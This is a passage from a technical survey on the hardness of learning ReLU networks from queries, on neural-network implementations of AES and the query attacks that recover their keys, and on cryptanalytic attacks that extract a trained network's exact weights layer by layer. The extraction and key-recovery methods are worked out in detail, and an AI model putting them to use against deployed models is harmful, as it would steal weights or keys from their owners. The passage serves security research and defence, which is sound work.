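If the box contains F_s, then D outputs 1 with probability at least 1/2 + δ, by assumption.

Now suppose the box contains R. Let ρ be the probability that the learner had already queried x*. Since D draws x* only after the learner has finished, ρ is at most m/2^k. In this case h may simply have stored the answer, so count the match as certain. If the learner never queried x*, then R(x*) is a coin flip independent of everything the learner saw, so it equals h(x*) with probability exactly 1/2. Altogether, D outputs 1 with probability at most

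ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = 1/2 + ρ/2 ≤ 1/2 + m/2^(k+1).

D's advantage is therefore at least δ − m/2^(k+1). For 128-bit inputs and a trillion queries, the subtracted term is about 10^−27. D takes little longer than the learner, so if δ is not negligible, D breaks the pseudorandom function.

Like the encryption argument, this proof covers improper learners. It also rules out approximate learning, as measured by mean squared error. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of 1/4. If a predictor had an error of at most 1/16, rounding its outputs to the nearest bit would give the right answer at least three quarters of the time, because each wrong bit requires a squared error of at least 1/4.

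### Angluin and Kharitonov's result

Valiant's argument applies to general circuits and leaves open whether simpler classes are easy to learn with queries. Angluin and Kharitonov answered this for several classes by adapting the encryption argument of Kearns and Valiant. The original argument does not cover a learner with queries, because such a learner also asks for the decryption of strings it has chosen, and the attacker cannot compute these answers from the public key. Angluin and Kharitonov therefore used encryption that stays secure even if the attacker can have any strings decrypted before receiving the ciphertext to be broken. Moni Naor and Moti Yung had built the first such scheme.

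If any one of three problems is hard, no polynomial-time learner with queries can predict all Boolean formulas, all threshold circuits of some constant depth, or all intersections of finite automata, even though queries make a single automaton learnable. The three problems are deciding whether a number is a square modulo a composite number, inverting RSA encryption, and factoring products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

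Shor's quantum algorithm solves all three problems. Qian cites a later result by Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram that covers attackers with quantum computers. If a structured version of LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn constant-depth threshold circuits on uniform inputs, even a quantum algorithm that can query many inputs in superposition.

Angluin and Kharitonov also found a way to make queries useless. Start with any function f, and replace it with a function that takes x together with a digital signature on x. The new function returns f(x) if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. The random examples come with valid signatures. A learner who wants the value of f at a new x has to forge a signature, so its queries return either 0 or an answer it has already seen. Using this construction, they proved that if one-way functions exist that no polynomial-size circuits can invert,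 then several classes are either learnable without queries or not learnable even with them. (The version without queries sets polynomial limits on the complexity of the target and of the input distribution.)

These classes include depth-two threshold circuits. Intersections of half-spaces are circuits of this kind, and Klivans and Sherstov showed that they are hard to learn from random examples. Together, the two results imply that depth-two threshold circuits are hard to learn even with queries, if the assumptions behind both results hold. But this hardness depends on a contrived input distribution. On uniformly random inputs, valid signatures almost never occur, so a program that always answers 0 predicts the modified function very well. A pseudorandom function, by contrast, is hard to predict on uniform inputs.

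### How shallow a pseudorandom function can be

Whether these results apply to a neural network depends on how many layers it needs to compute a pseudorandom function. The relevant circuits are those in TC0, which have polynomial size, constant depth, and majority gates as well as AND, OR and NOT gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its input bits are 1. With five inputs whose sum is S, two ReLUs compute it:

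ReLU(S − 2) − ReLU(S − 3).

As S goes from 0 to 5, this expression takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Changing the constants gives AND, which is 1 only at S = 5, and OR, which is 1 from S = 1 onward. The next layer can do the subtraction in its weighted sum and compute NOT as 1 − x. A circuit with L layers of gates therefore becomes a ReLU network with L hidden layers and at most two neurons per gate.

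The original construction by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali is too deep for this purpose. It uses a generator that stretches an n-bit seed into 2n random-looking bits. For each input bit in turn, the function keeps the left half of the output if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1, and uses that half as the next seed. A k-bit input takes k rounds, and each round depends on the result of the previous one.

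Naor and Reingold, in *Number theoretic constructions of efficient pseudo random functions*, replaced the sequence of rounds with products that constant-depth TC0 circuits can compute. In their construction from DDH, the key consists of secret exponents a₀, a₁, …, a_k. The function multiplies a₀ by every aᵢ for which xᵢ = 1, then raises a public element g to that product. A toy version uses multiplication mod 23, with g = 2 and secret exponents 3, 4 and 5. For the inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11, the products are 3, 12, 15 and 60. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps mod 23, so the outputs are 8, 2, 16 and 9. Given the first three outputs, distinguishing the fourth from a random power of g is a DDH problem with 8 as the public element.

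Chen and colleagues report that Krause and Lucks reduced the depth of a pseudorandom function based on the decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) assumption to four in *Pseudorandom functions in TC0 and cryptographic limitations to proving lower bounds* (2001). If DDH holds, ReLU networks with four hidden layers are therefore hard to learn on bit inputs, even when the learner can choose queries. Researchers have been asking since the early 1990s whether TC0 contains a pseudorandom function of depth three, and no one has found one based on a widely believed assumption.

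To resist attackers with quantum computers, the function has to rely on lattices instead. Chen and colleagues cite constructions by Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen and by Banerjee and Peikert as giving some larger constant depth from LWE. But Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026) write in *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* that the constant-depth version of the first construction relies on Ring-LWE, a structured form of LWE, and needs noise smaller than the modulus by more than any polynomial factor. They also state that all earlier lattice-based functions of even logarithmic depth relied on Ring-LWE. On this account, plain LWE is not known to give constant depth. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for some structured versions of LWE is too slow to contradict a theorem about polynomial-time learners.

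Less established assumptions would allow shallower functions. In 2018, Boneh, Ishai and colleagues proposed a weak pseudorandom function (PRF) that applies a secret linear map mod 2 and then a public linear map mod 3. They also proposed a similar function of depth three, meant to resist attackers who choose the inputs. A layer of ReLUs can count mod 2 or mod 3 the same way it computes LWR labels, so three hidden layers would be enough if the depth-three function is secure. There is little evidence that such designs are secure. Chen, Ji and Li (2025) showed that a version of the underlying problem is as hard as LWE for certain large moduli, but found no such proof for constant moduli such as 2 and 3. Hu, Leander and colleagues broke several recent weak PRFs of this type in *Cryptanalysis of Two Alternating Moduli Weak PRFs* (2026).

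### Making weak functions strong

Weak pseudorandom functions are easier to build, so a way to strengthen them without adding much depth would be useful. A common shortcut is to hash the input before applying the weak function, but proving this secure requires further assumptions. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues found a construction that assumes only that the weak function is secure.

The construction stores a list of random strings in the secret key for each level of a tree. It hashes the input and divides the result into chunks. Each chunk selects one string from the list for its level. The construction then applies the weak function to that string and uses the output as the key for the next level. An attacker can influence which strings are selected, but the strings are random and secret, so the weak function only receives random inputs.

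The circuit stays shallow because the key length at each level is about the square root of the previous level's. If the first key has 65,536 bits, the next has 256. The logarithm of the length halves at each level, so if the weak function has logarithmic depth, the total depth of all the levels is at most about twice that of the first.

The keys near the bottom are too short to be secure on their own, so the proof relies instead on the hash, which is likely to send any polynomial number of different inputs down separate branches within a constant number of levels. At these upper levels, the keys are still long enough for the weak function's security to apply. Below them, a secret random string XORed into each output ensures that a uniformly random key always produces a uniformly random output, so the answers for different inputs stay random and independent through the remaining levels. The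 hash may fail to separate the inputs in one tree, so the construction XORs the outputs of many independent trees, and it is enough for the hash to separate them in at least one.

This gives the first pseudorandom functions of logarithmic depth from plain LWE with noise only polynomially smaller than the modulus, and from learning parity with noise. If either assumption holds, ReLU networks with logarithmically many hidden layers are hard to learn from queries on bit inputs.

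The construction does not give the same result for constant depth. The theorem applies to weak functions of at least logarithmic depth, so for a constant-depth function such as Qian's, it guarantees only a strong function of logarithmic depth. The construction has log log log λ levels, where λ is the length of the first key. That is at most three for λ up to 2^256, but it has no fixed upper limit, and each level can be computed only after the one above. The only known constant-depth functions that resist chosen queries under well-studied assumptions therefore still come from number theory or structured lattices.

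All of these theorems, and the circuits behind them, deal with inputs made of bits. The five-input majority gate works correctly only if its inputs are 0s and 1s. If every input is 1/2, then S = 2.5 and the gate's two ReLUs together give 0.5, a value that never occurs in the original circuit. An attacker can submit such inputs to any network that accepts real numbers, and the security proofs do not cover what the resulting intermediate values might reveal about the key.

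## What changes when a network with a secret key is queried with real numbers?

A network that computes a keyed function correctly on bits also has an output at every point between them, and these extra outputs can reveal the key. A single neuron with four inputs is enough to show this:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ − 5).

On four-bit inputs, f is 1 at the secret, 1011, and 0 at the other fifteen. Each weight is 2 where the secret has a 1 and −2 where it has a 0. If the attacker can submit only bits, each output of 0 rules out only one candidate, so the search may take 16 queries.

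With real numbers, five queries are enough to recover the secret. At (10, 0, 0, 0) the output is 20 − 5 = 15, so the neuron is on and f is linear nearby. Adding 1 to each coordinate in turn gives 17, 13, 17 and 17, which are changes of +2, −2, +2 and +2. The signs of these changes give the secret, 1011. If the first query had returned 0, the secret would have started with 0, and the attacker could have taken the same steps from (−10, 0, 0, 0).

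Adi Shamir's talk *Deep Neural Cryptography* describes a version of the attack that finds an n-bit secret in n queries, using only whether each output is zero. Each query starts from the centre (0.5, …, 0.5) and adds n to one coordinate. The output is positive if the secret has a 1 in that position and zero otherwise. In the talk's four-bit example, (4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 5 and (0.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 0. A 128-bit secret takes 128 queries, while a search using only binary inputs could take 2^128.

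### Extracting an AES key

Shamir calls such a neuron a corner function because, when its inputs are bits, it is nonzero at only one corner of the cube of possible inputs. Adding up corner functions can produce any function of a few bits, which is enough to build a cipher. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) does this for AES, the standard block cipher, and then breaks the resulting network. Shamir is one of the paper's four authors. It first appeared in 2025 as *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*.

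AES-128 encrypts 128 bits at a time with a 128-bit key. It first XORs each plaintext bit with a key bit. It then runs several rounds, each of which replaces every byte using a fixed public table called the S-box, mixes the bytes, and XORs in more bits derived from the key. Two neurons can compute the XOR of a plaintext bit x and a key bit k:

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

Each output bit of the S-box is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible bytes, so it is a sum of 128 corner functions. All eight output bits need 1,024 neurons in one hidden layer. Gerault and colleagues call such a network the natural implementation of the cipher. Someone has to set its weights by hand. According to Shamir, every attempt to train a network to compute AES has failed, because the network can memorise its training pairs but cannot predict the outputs for new inputs.

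On real inputs, the XOR formula gives the distance between x and k. Suppose the attacker submits a plaintext twice, replacing a bit x = 0 with 0.1 and then with −0.1. If k = 0, the distance is 0.1 both times, so the ciphertexts are identical. If k = 1, the distances are 0.9 and 1.1, and this difference usually carries through the remaining rounds to the ciphertext. A pair of queries can therefore test one key bit, and the number of queries grows linearly with the length of the key. The attack recovered the key of full AES-128 in every trial. In a sample run of the code released with *Deep Neural Cryptography*, it used 512 pairs to find all 128 bits. Shamir explains that the same test works on networks with smooth sigmoid neurons.

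Two neurons can clip an input to the range from 0 to 1 by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Clipping every input this way stops the attacker from comparing 0.1 with −0.1, but the attacker can still recover the key through the S-box. The weighted sum in each of the S-box's corner functions can be strictly below 0 at every corner but one, as in the four-bit example, where it is −1 or less at every corner except 1011. A small change to the inputs then changes the S-box output bits that are 1 and leaves those that are 0 unchanged. All eight output bits stay unchanged only if they are all 0, which happens for exactly one S-box input, 01010010.

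The attacker therefore tries different values for one plaintext byte, querying each value with and without a slight change, until the change leaves the ciphertext the same. If this happens at 11110000, the key byte is 11110000 XOR 01010010, or 10100010. Trying all 256 values for each of the 16 bytes takes 4,096 pairs of queries, which is the number in the sample run against clipped inputs. This attack also succeeded every time.

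Later papers disagree on how much of a longer key these attacks can recover. Kwangjo Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports a linear-time attack that found the full key in every experiment with 1,000 random keys, for key lengths of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Five months later, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, wrote that the known attacks recover only the first round key, the 128 bits that AES XORs with the plaintext. These bits are the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. Kim and Lee recover the other half in about 2^39 (550 billion) queries.

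### Hiding the outputs between bits

Rounding every input to a bit would stop these attacks, but a ReLU network cannot do this because its output changes continuously with its input. A network that returns 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 must also return every value in between. Gerault and colleagues therefore allow the rounding to fail in part of the input space and force the output to zero there.

Their construction starts with any network that computes the cipher correctly on bits. Each input first passes through a steep step:

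STEP(x) = 3·[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)].

This is 0 for inputs up to 1/3 and 1 for inputs from 2/3 upwards. The cipher network therefore receives only bits unless some input lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Another function detects such inputs:

RECT(x) = 3·[ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1)].

RECT rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/3, stays at 1 until x = 2/3, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The mask is the sum of RECT over all inputs. The construction also applies STEP to the cipher network's outputs to keep them between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the mask from each output and sets any negative result to 0. If any input lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the mask is at least 1 and every output is 0. If all inputs are bits, the mask is 0 and the network returns the correct ciphertext.

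Suppose all inputs are bits except one, which is 0.9. STEP turns 0.9 into 1, and the mask is 0.3. Each output is then 0.7 where the ciphertext of the rounded plaintext has a 1, and 0 where it has a 0. An attacker could compute these outputs from an ordinary encryption of the rounded plaintext, because neither STEP nor the mask depends on the key. The same holds for every real input, so real queries reveal nothing about the key that bit queries would not.

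The protection adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of inputs and outputs. In the benchmarks published with the code, it increased the time to encrypt one block by 2.8% and the time to encrypt a batch of 10,000 blocks by 0.3%.

The construction also protects networks that check digital signatures. Such a network contains no secret key, but an attacker might find a list of real numbers that it accepts as a signature. With the construction, rounding any accepted list gives a valid ordinary signature, so finding such a list is as hard as forging a signature.

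The proof compares real-number queries with bit queries, so the protected network is only as secure as the function it computes on bits. The protected four-bit neuron still reveals its secret after at most 16 bit queries, and a network that computes a parity reveals its secret after n. In a later version of the talk, Shamir claims that the method also protects all the other weights in a network, because extraction attacks cannot distinguish them from the weights that store the key. This claim goes further than the proof, which does not cover weights that bit queries reveal. The mask would also make an ordinary image classifier useless, because a single mid-grey pixel would set every output to zero when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

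The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic. Kim and Lee recovered the first round key of the protected AES-128 network, which gives the whole key, with 128 chosen queries in floating-point arithmetic. Their attack uses an input value that STEP fails to round to a bit, and they found such values in all four number formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits.

Rounding to three significant digits, for example, can cause such a failure. If x = 200, and 1/3 and 2/3 are stored as 0.333 and 0.667, the two differences in STEP are 199.667 and 199.333, which round to 200 and 199. STEP therefore returns 3·(200 − 199) = 3, while RECT returns 3·(200 − 200 − 199 + 199) = 0. The cipher network receives a "bit" of 3, and the mask does not hide the result. Kim and Lee block their attack by clamping every input to the range from 0 to 1 before STEP. It is an open question whether the whole construction can be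 proved secure in finite precision.

### The Daniely–Vardi lift

In 2021, Daniely and Vardi combined rounding with a penalty to extend hardness results from bits to Gaussian inputs. Their method, called a lift, takes a network f that computes a hard function on d bits and builds a network F that accepts any d real numbers. F treats a positive number as a 1 and a negative number as a 0. Chen and colleagues describe the lift using two small functions that depend on a small width δ.

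The soft sign replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp:

N₁(t) = [ReLU(t + δ) − ReLU(t − δ)] / (2δ).

The rounding function is 0 for t below −δ and 1 for t above δ. Between these points it gives a fraction, so the rounding is unreliable.

The penalty marks the unreliable inputs:

N₂(t) = [ReLU(t + 2δ) − ReLU(t + δ) − ReLU(t − δ) + ReLU(t − 2δ)] / δ.

It is 1 wherever t is within δ of zero, falls to 0 at a distance of 2δ, and stays at 0 beyond that.

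The lifted network applies the soft sign to every input, runs f on the results, subtracts the penalties for all inputs and applies a final ReLU:

F(z) = ReLU(f(N₁(z₁), …, N₁(z_d)) − N₂(z₁) − … − N₂(z_d)).

Suppose δ = 0.1 and f is a function of two bits with f(1, 0) = 1. At z = (0.7, −0.15), the soft sign gives the bits 1 and 0. The penalties are 0 and 0.5, so F returns 0.5. At z = (0.7, 0.05), the soft sign gives 1 and 0.75. Since 0.75 is not a bit, the output of f might depend on the key in an unplanned way. But the penalty for 0.05 is 1, so F returns 0 as long as f returns at most 1.

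A network built from majority gates meets this condition, because each gate's output stays between 0 and 1 even when its inputs are fractions.

Replacing the soft sign with the true sign does not change any output of F. The two agree when every input is at least δ away from zero, and otherwise the penalty makes F zero with either one. Anyone who can query f can therefore compute F(z) by rounding z to bits by sign, querying f at those bits, subtracting the penalties and applying the ReLU. One bit query is enough to answer any real query, even one that an attacker aims at the soft sign's ramp.

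The penalty is necessary when attackers choose their inputs. A steeper ramp would make fractions rarer on random inputs, but an attacker could still find and query the points where fractions occur.

The lift adds two hidden layers, one before f to compute the soft signs and one after it for the final ReLU. The first layer can also compute the penalties, which are never negative and so pass unchanged through one extra neuron in each layer of f until F uses them.

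### Hardness for value queries at any point

Chen and colleagues used the lift to prove the following theorem. Suppose polynomial-size ReLU networks with L hidden layers can compute a pseudorandom function (PRF) from d bits to one bit. Then no efficient learner can approximate every polynomial-size ReLU network with L + 2 hidden layers to within an average squared error of 1/16 on standard Gaussian inputs, even with value queries at any real point. As far as they knew, this was the first hardness result for learning from queries on a continuous domain.

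For the proof, suppose such a learner exists and has access to F, the lift of a PRF f with a random key. An attacker who can query f on bits can answer each of the learner's queries to F with one query to f. The learner finally outputs a predictor h for F.

The attacker then uses h to predict f at a random bit string x. For each bit, the attacker draws a Gaussian number and sets its sign to positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. Because the bits are uniformly random, the resulting point z has exactly the Gaussian distribution on which h is accurate. The attacker predicts 1 if h(z) is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

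This prediction can be wrong for two reasons. First, the penalty may be nonzero, in which case F(z) might differ from f(x). Any given input lies within 2δ of zero with probability at most about 1.6δ, so for d = 128 and δ = 0.00005 the penalty is nonzero about 1% of the time. Second, h(z) may be on the wrong side of 1/2 even when F(z) = f(x). An average squared error of 1/16 allows this at most a quarter of the time. The prediction is therefore right at least about 74% of the time, which is impossible if f is pseudorandom.

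The largest weights in these small functions are about 1/δ, or 20,000 here, so the proof doesn't depend on enormous weights. The lift works for Gaussian inputs and for other distributions with independent, symmetric coordinates that are not too concentrated around any one value. A designer can create a hard network by drawing a random key, but the theorem doesn't apply to weights from ordinary training.

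The depth at which networks become hard to learn depends on the shallowest available PRF. A PRF based on decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH) has depth four, so if DDH holds, ReLU networks with six hidden layers are hard to learn from value queries. The depth-three candidate proposed by Boneh, Ishai and colleagues would reduce the six layers to five, but it relies on a much less tested assumption. The logarithmic-depth PRFs by Ding and colleagues also need only two more layers.

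Chen and colleagues' one-layer lift would also give hardness for networks with five hidden layers, assuming DDH, but it works only for functions of a special form, and PRFs need not have that form.

Chen and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that uses value queries to learn every network with one hidden layer. Neither their theorem nor this algorithm settles whether all networks with between two and five hidden layers are learnable from value queries. Chen and colleagues expect that a complete answer would require finding out how shallow a PRF can be.

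## How do attacks recover the exact weights of a ReLU network?

Like the attack on the four-bit neuron, attacks on ordinary trained networks recover the weights by measuring how the output responds to small changes in the input. The attacker compares the network's slope on the two sides of a critical point, where one neuron switches between off and on. All other neurons stay as they were, so the difference reveals the weights of the neuron that switched. Once the attacker knows the whole first hidden layer, they can compute its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

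The attacks assume a fully connected network, in which every neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as input. They also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any real numbers as inputs, and receives the network's raw outputs in 64-bit precision.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2).

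The attacker searches along the line x₂ = 0. At x₁ = −2, 1 and 4, the outputs are 0, 9 and 25. A second query very close to each point gives the slope along the line, which is 0, 6 and 5. The slope changes between −2 and 1, so there is at least one critical point between them. If there is only one, it is where the line on the left, 0, crosses the line on the right, 6x₁ + 3. They cross at x₁ = −0.5, and a query there returns the predicted output, 0. Between 1 and 4, the lines 6x₁ + 3 and 5x₁ + 5 cross at x₁ = 2, where the network returns the predicted 15. Carlini and colleagues used this shortcut in 2020 because a plain binary search needs about one query per bit of precision.

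The shortcut can fail. If the attacker compares x₁ = −2 directly with x₁ = 4, the lines 0 and 5x₁ + 5 cross at x₁ = −1. The predicted and real outputs are both 0 there, but the network has no bend at that point. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) therefore also checks that the slope changes at the predicted point. If it does not, the attack splits the interval and searches each half.

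The attacker also measures the slope in the x₂ direction. Along the search line, the gradient (the pair of slopes) is (0, 0) up to x₁ = −0.5, (6, −3) from there to x₁ = 2, and (5, −4) after that. It changes by (6, −3) at the first critical point and by (−1, −1) at the second. The first change is the first neuron's input weights, (2, −1), multiplied by its output weight, 3. The second is (1, 1) multiplied by −1.

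The attacker sees only these products, but this does not matter, because rescaling a neuron leaves the function unchanged. They can write the first neuron's input weights as (1, −0.5) and its output weight as 6. Weights known up to a common factor are called the neuron's signature. At the critical point (−0.5, 0), the weighted sum plus the bias b must be zero, so −0.5 + b = 0 and b = 0.5. The recovered neuron, 6·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5), equals the original.

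### Which side is on

The change in gradient at a critical point does not show which side the neuron is active on. For example, 6·ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5) and 6·ReLU(−x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5) are different functions, but along the line x₂ = 0, both gradients change by (6, −3) from left to right at x₁ = −0.5. The first neuron is active on the right, with gradient (6, −3), and the second is active on the left, with gradient (−6, 3). Each neuron has one such unknown sign, so a layer of n neurons has 2^n possible sign combinations.

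An attacker can find a neuron's sign by moving the input so that only that neuron's weighted sum changes. From (−0.5, 0), a step of (1, −1) leaves the second neuron's sum, x₁ + x₂ − 2, unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 9, but stays at 0 after the opposite step, so the first neuron is on towards larger x₁. From (2, 0), a step of (1, 2) leaves the first neuron's sum unchanged. The output falls from 15 to 12, but stays at 15 after the opposite step, so the second neuron is on where x₁ + x₂ is larger than 2.

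Canales-Martínez and colleagues find all the signs in a layer by solving one set of equations. Near any input, the gradient is a sum of the layer's signatures, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient, and the coefficient is zero for any neuron that is off. At (0, 0) the gradient is (6, −3), which equals 6·(1, −0.5) + 0·(1, 1), so the first neuron is on and the second is off. This gives both signs. Only the output weights are still unknown, and a few more linear equations give them.

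Both methods need at least as many independent directions of movement as the layer has neurons. An attacker usually has enough for the first layer but often not for later ones.

### Peeling off the layers

In a deeper network, the line search finds critical points from every layer, and the attacker must work out which belong to the first. The boundary of a first-layer neuron, where its weighted sum is zero, is flat across the whole input space, so all its critical points give the same signature. The boundary of a deeper neuron bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, so its apparent signature varies from place to place. Carlini and colleagues compute a signature at every critical point they find and keep the signatures that recur. If the search is equally likely to hit each of the network's N neurons, somewhat more than N log N critical points are enough to find each neuron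 at least twice.

Once the first layer is known, the attacker can compute the second layer's input for any network input, but can't choose it freely, because ReLU outputs are never negative and about half the first-layer neurons are off at a typical input. The attacker therefore moves the input randomly by small amounts around a critical point, calculates how the first layer's outputs change, measures the bend in the network's output, and solves linear equations for the weights. This gives no information about weights attached to first-layer neurons that are off at that point.

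Other critical points of the same neuron can supply the missing entries. Suppose one point gives the partial signature (2, −4, ?, 6) and another gives (1, −2, 5, ?). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, so the attacker doubles the second signature and merges the two into (2, −4, 10, 6). A real attack requires agreement on more entries, because one matching ratio could be a coincidence. If entries are still missing, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary through the input space until the neurons corresponding to those entries switch on.

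This matching step depends on different neurons having clearly different weights. The TraintoDefend defence changes how similar the weights are, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) counters it with a grouping method that adapts to the change.

### From one hidden layer to three

In 1991 Eric Baum used queries to locate the boundaries of hidden neurons with yes-or-no outputs. He proved that his algorithm learns networks with one hidden layer of up to four such neurons in polynomial time. In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues built a practical attack on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. When used on a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights, it produced a copy whose outputs were wrong by as much as 34. Carlini and colleagues later copied the same network almost exactly, using two and a half times as many queries.

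In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording published a method that works for deeper networks in theory, but their implementation recovered at most two layers. On a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each, it used about four million queries and left a worst-case error of about 0.1. Carlini and colleagues needed 66,000 queries for the same network and left a worst-case error of 4 × 10^−12. With two layers of 20 neurons each, Rolnick and Kording's method failed in all ten attempts, while Carlini and colleagues' method succeeded with 140,000 queries. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers, of 20, 10 and 10 neurons, and took about 230,000 queries, with a worst-case error of 9 × 10^−8.

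The need to find each neuron's sign limited the attack. When it could not move one neuron's sum on its own, it tried every combination of signs in the layer. For each combination, it calculated the layer's outputs at several critical points of a single neuron in the next layer. If the signs are right, one set of weights makes that neuron's sum zero at all of these points. The test needs few queries, but the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has 2^256.

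### Finding signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this exponential search. Their test case was an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million weights. The equations described above need 256 independent directions, but at a typical input, small changes could move the first layer's outputs in only about 127, because the other neurons were off. The number fell to 80 after the second layer and settled at about 68 from the fourth onwards.

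Their main new method, the neuron wiggle, works with fewer directions. Starting from a critical point of the target neuron, the attacker takes a small step that changes the neuron's sum as much as possible, and then the opposite step. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is on, because the neuron adds to the change only there. The other neurons in the layer also respond to the steps and can hide this difference, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote.

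The votes are less reliable in the last hidden layer, because each neuron's effect on the output there is the same for every input. If that effect is small, trying other critical points does not help. But because the effects are fixed, the attacker can measure them once and combine equations from many inputs to find all the signs in that layer.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues calculate that finding all 2,048 signs takes 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, based on an average of about four minutes per neuron, with the 256 neurons of each layer processed in parallel. When they tried the wiggle on all eight layers, it got ten signs wrong, each in a close vote. Three of these errors were in layers that needed the wiggle, because other methods recovered every sign correctly in the first two layers and the last.

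The experiment took all the signatures as given, so it showed that signs were no longer an obstacle for this network if the signatures could be found first. Nobody had found them beyond the first few layers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) found that extraction takes longer with each layer, because a full signature requires critical points that together switch on every neuron in the previous layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 study attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons and had found only six neurons in the fourth layer after 36 hours. *Beyond Slow Signs* also found that many close votes stayed close however many critical points were added.

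### Why signatures fail in deeper layers

Liu and colleagues found two faults in how earlier attacks recovered signatures. One is that there may be too few equations to determine the weights. Suppose three neurons are active in the previous layer, but only two are active in the layer before it. The three outputs can then change in only two independent ways, however the attacker moves the input, so the attacker gets two equations for three weights. The problem becomes more common with depth, because a single layer with few active neurons limits all the layers after it. In a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave enough equations. The older attack solved the equations anyway and got wrong signatures.

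The fix is to combine critical points that don't individually determine a neuron's weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 2, 3). At one critical point, the attacker learns that w₁ + w₃ = 4 and w₂ + w₃ = 5, so the weights have the form (4 − t, 5 − t, t), up to scale. At another, where the scale is different and unknown, the attacker learns that w₁ + w₂ = w₃. Substituting the first form into this equation gives 9 − 2t = t, so t = 3 and the weights are (1, 2, 3).

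With only three weights, however, such a solution nearly always exists, even if the two points belong to different neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore merge two points only if there are more equations than unknowns, which makes a chance solution very unlikely. Merging points this way made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable.

The other fault is that signatures from deeper layers can also recur. If two critical points of a deeper neuron have the same neurons switched on in all the layers between, their apparent signatures match, and the attack mistakes the deeper neuron for one in the target layer. To detect this, Liu and colleagues extend the recovered boundary to about 100 places where it should meet the boundaries of known neurons, and query the network there. If the real boundary is not where expected, an unknown neuron must have bent it, so the critical point belongs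 to a deeper layer. They also discard groups of matching signatures that are unusually small, lack many entries, or match points already known to belong to deeper layers.

This confusion is rare in wide networks. In an attack on the fourth of 16 hidden layers, each with 256 neurons, only three of the 189 groups found came from deeper layers. But comparing all the critical points became so slow that the attack reached the limits of the researchers' hardware.

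To recover the signs, they combined the two main methods of Canales-Martínez and colleagues. They used the signs of neurons with a clear vote in the wiggle test to fill in missing information in the equations, then solved for the remaining signs. On the 256-neuron image classifier, with a limited number of critical points, the wiggle test alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combination got none wrong. This comparison again assumed that all earlier layers were known.

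Liu and colleagues then ran the complete attack, which recovers each layer using the weights already recovered for the previous ones. They tested it on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and two trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table shows the share of effective weights they recovered. A weight is effective if it can influence the output somewhere in the region they searched.

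| Hidden layer | CIFAR-10, 8 neurons per layer | MNIST, 8 neurons per layer | MNIST, 16 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 85.4% | 91.6% |
| 6 | 90.5% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| 7 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 76.4% |
| 8 | 93.0% | 92.9% | not reached |

The attack on the CIFAR-10 network took about 20 hours on a desktop processor and over 900 million queries. It recovered 99.9% of all effective weights, but the first layer holds 24,576 of the network's roughly 25,000 weights, so this figure is a poor measure of recovery in the deeper layers. A better measure is the share of inputs for which the copy has every weight it needs, which was 73%. The copy's outputs were within 0.04% of the true values on about the same share of inputs. Much of the shortfall came from one missing weight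 in the fourth layer, which matters for 23% of inputs.

More queries can find some of the missing weights but not all. An attack can recover the weight from an earlier neuron to a later one only if the earlier neuron is on at one of the later neuron's critical points. Sometimes the earlier neuron is off at all of them, even though both neurons are on together elsewhere, so the weight affects the output but current methods cannot find it. In the smaller MNIST network, eight effective weights were unreachable for this reason. Doubling the number of critical points recovered none of them, though it reduced the number of other missing effective weights from 11 to five. A neuron that never switches in the searched region has no critical points there. With numerical outputs this does little harm, because such a neuron is either irrelevant or acts as a linear function that the later layers can absorb.

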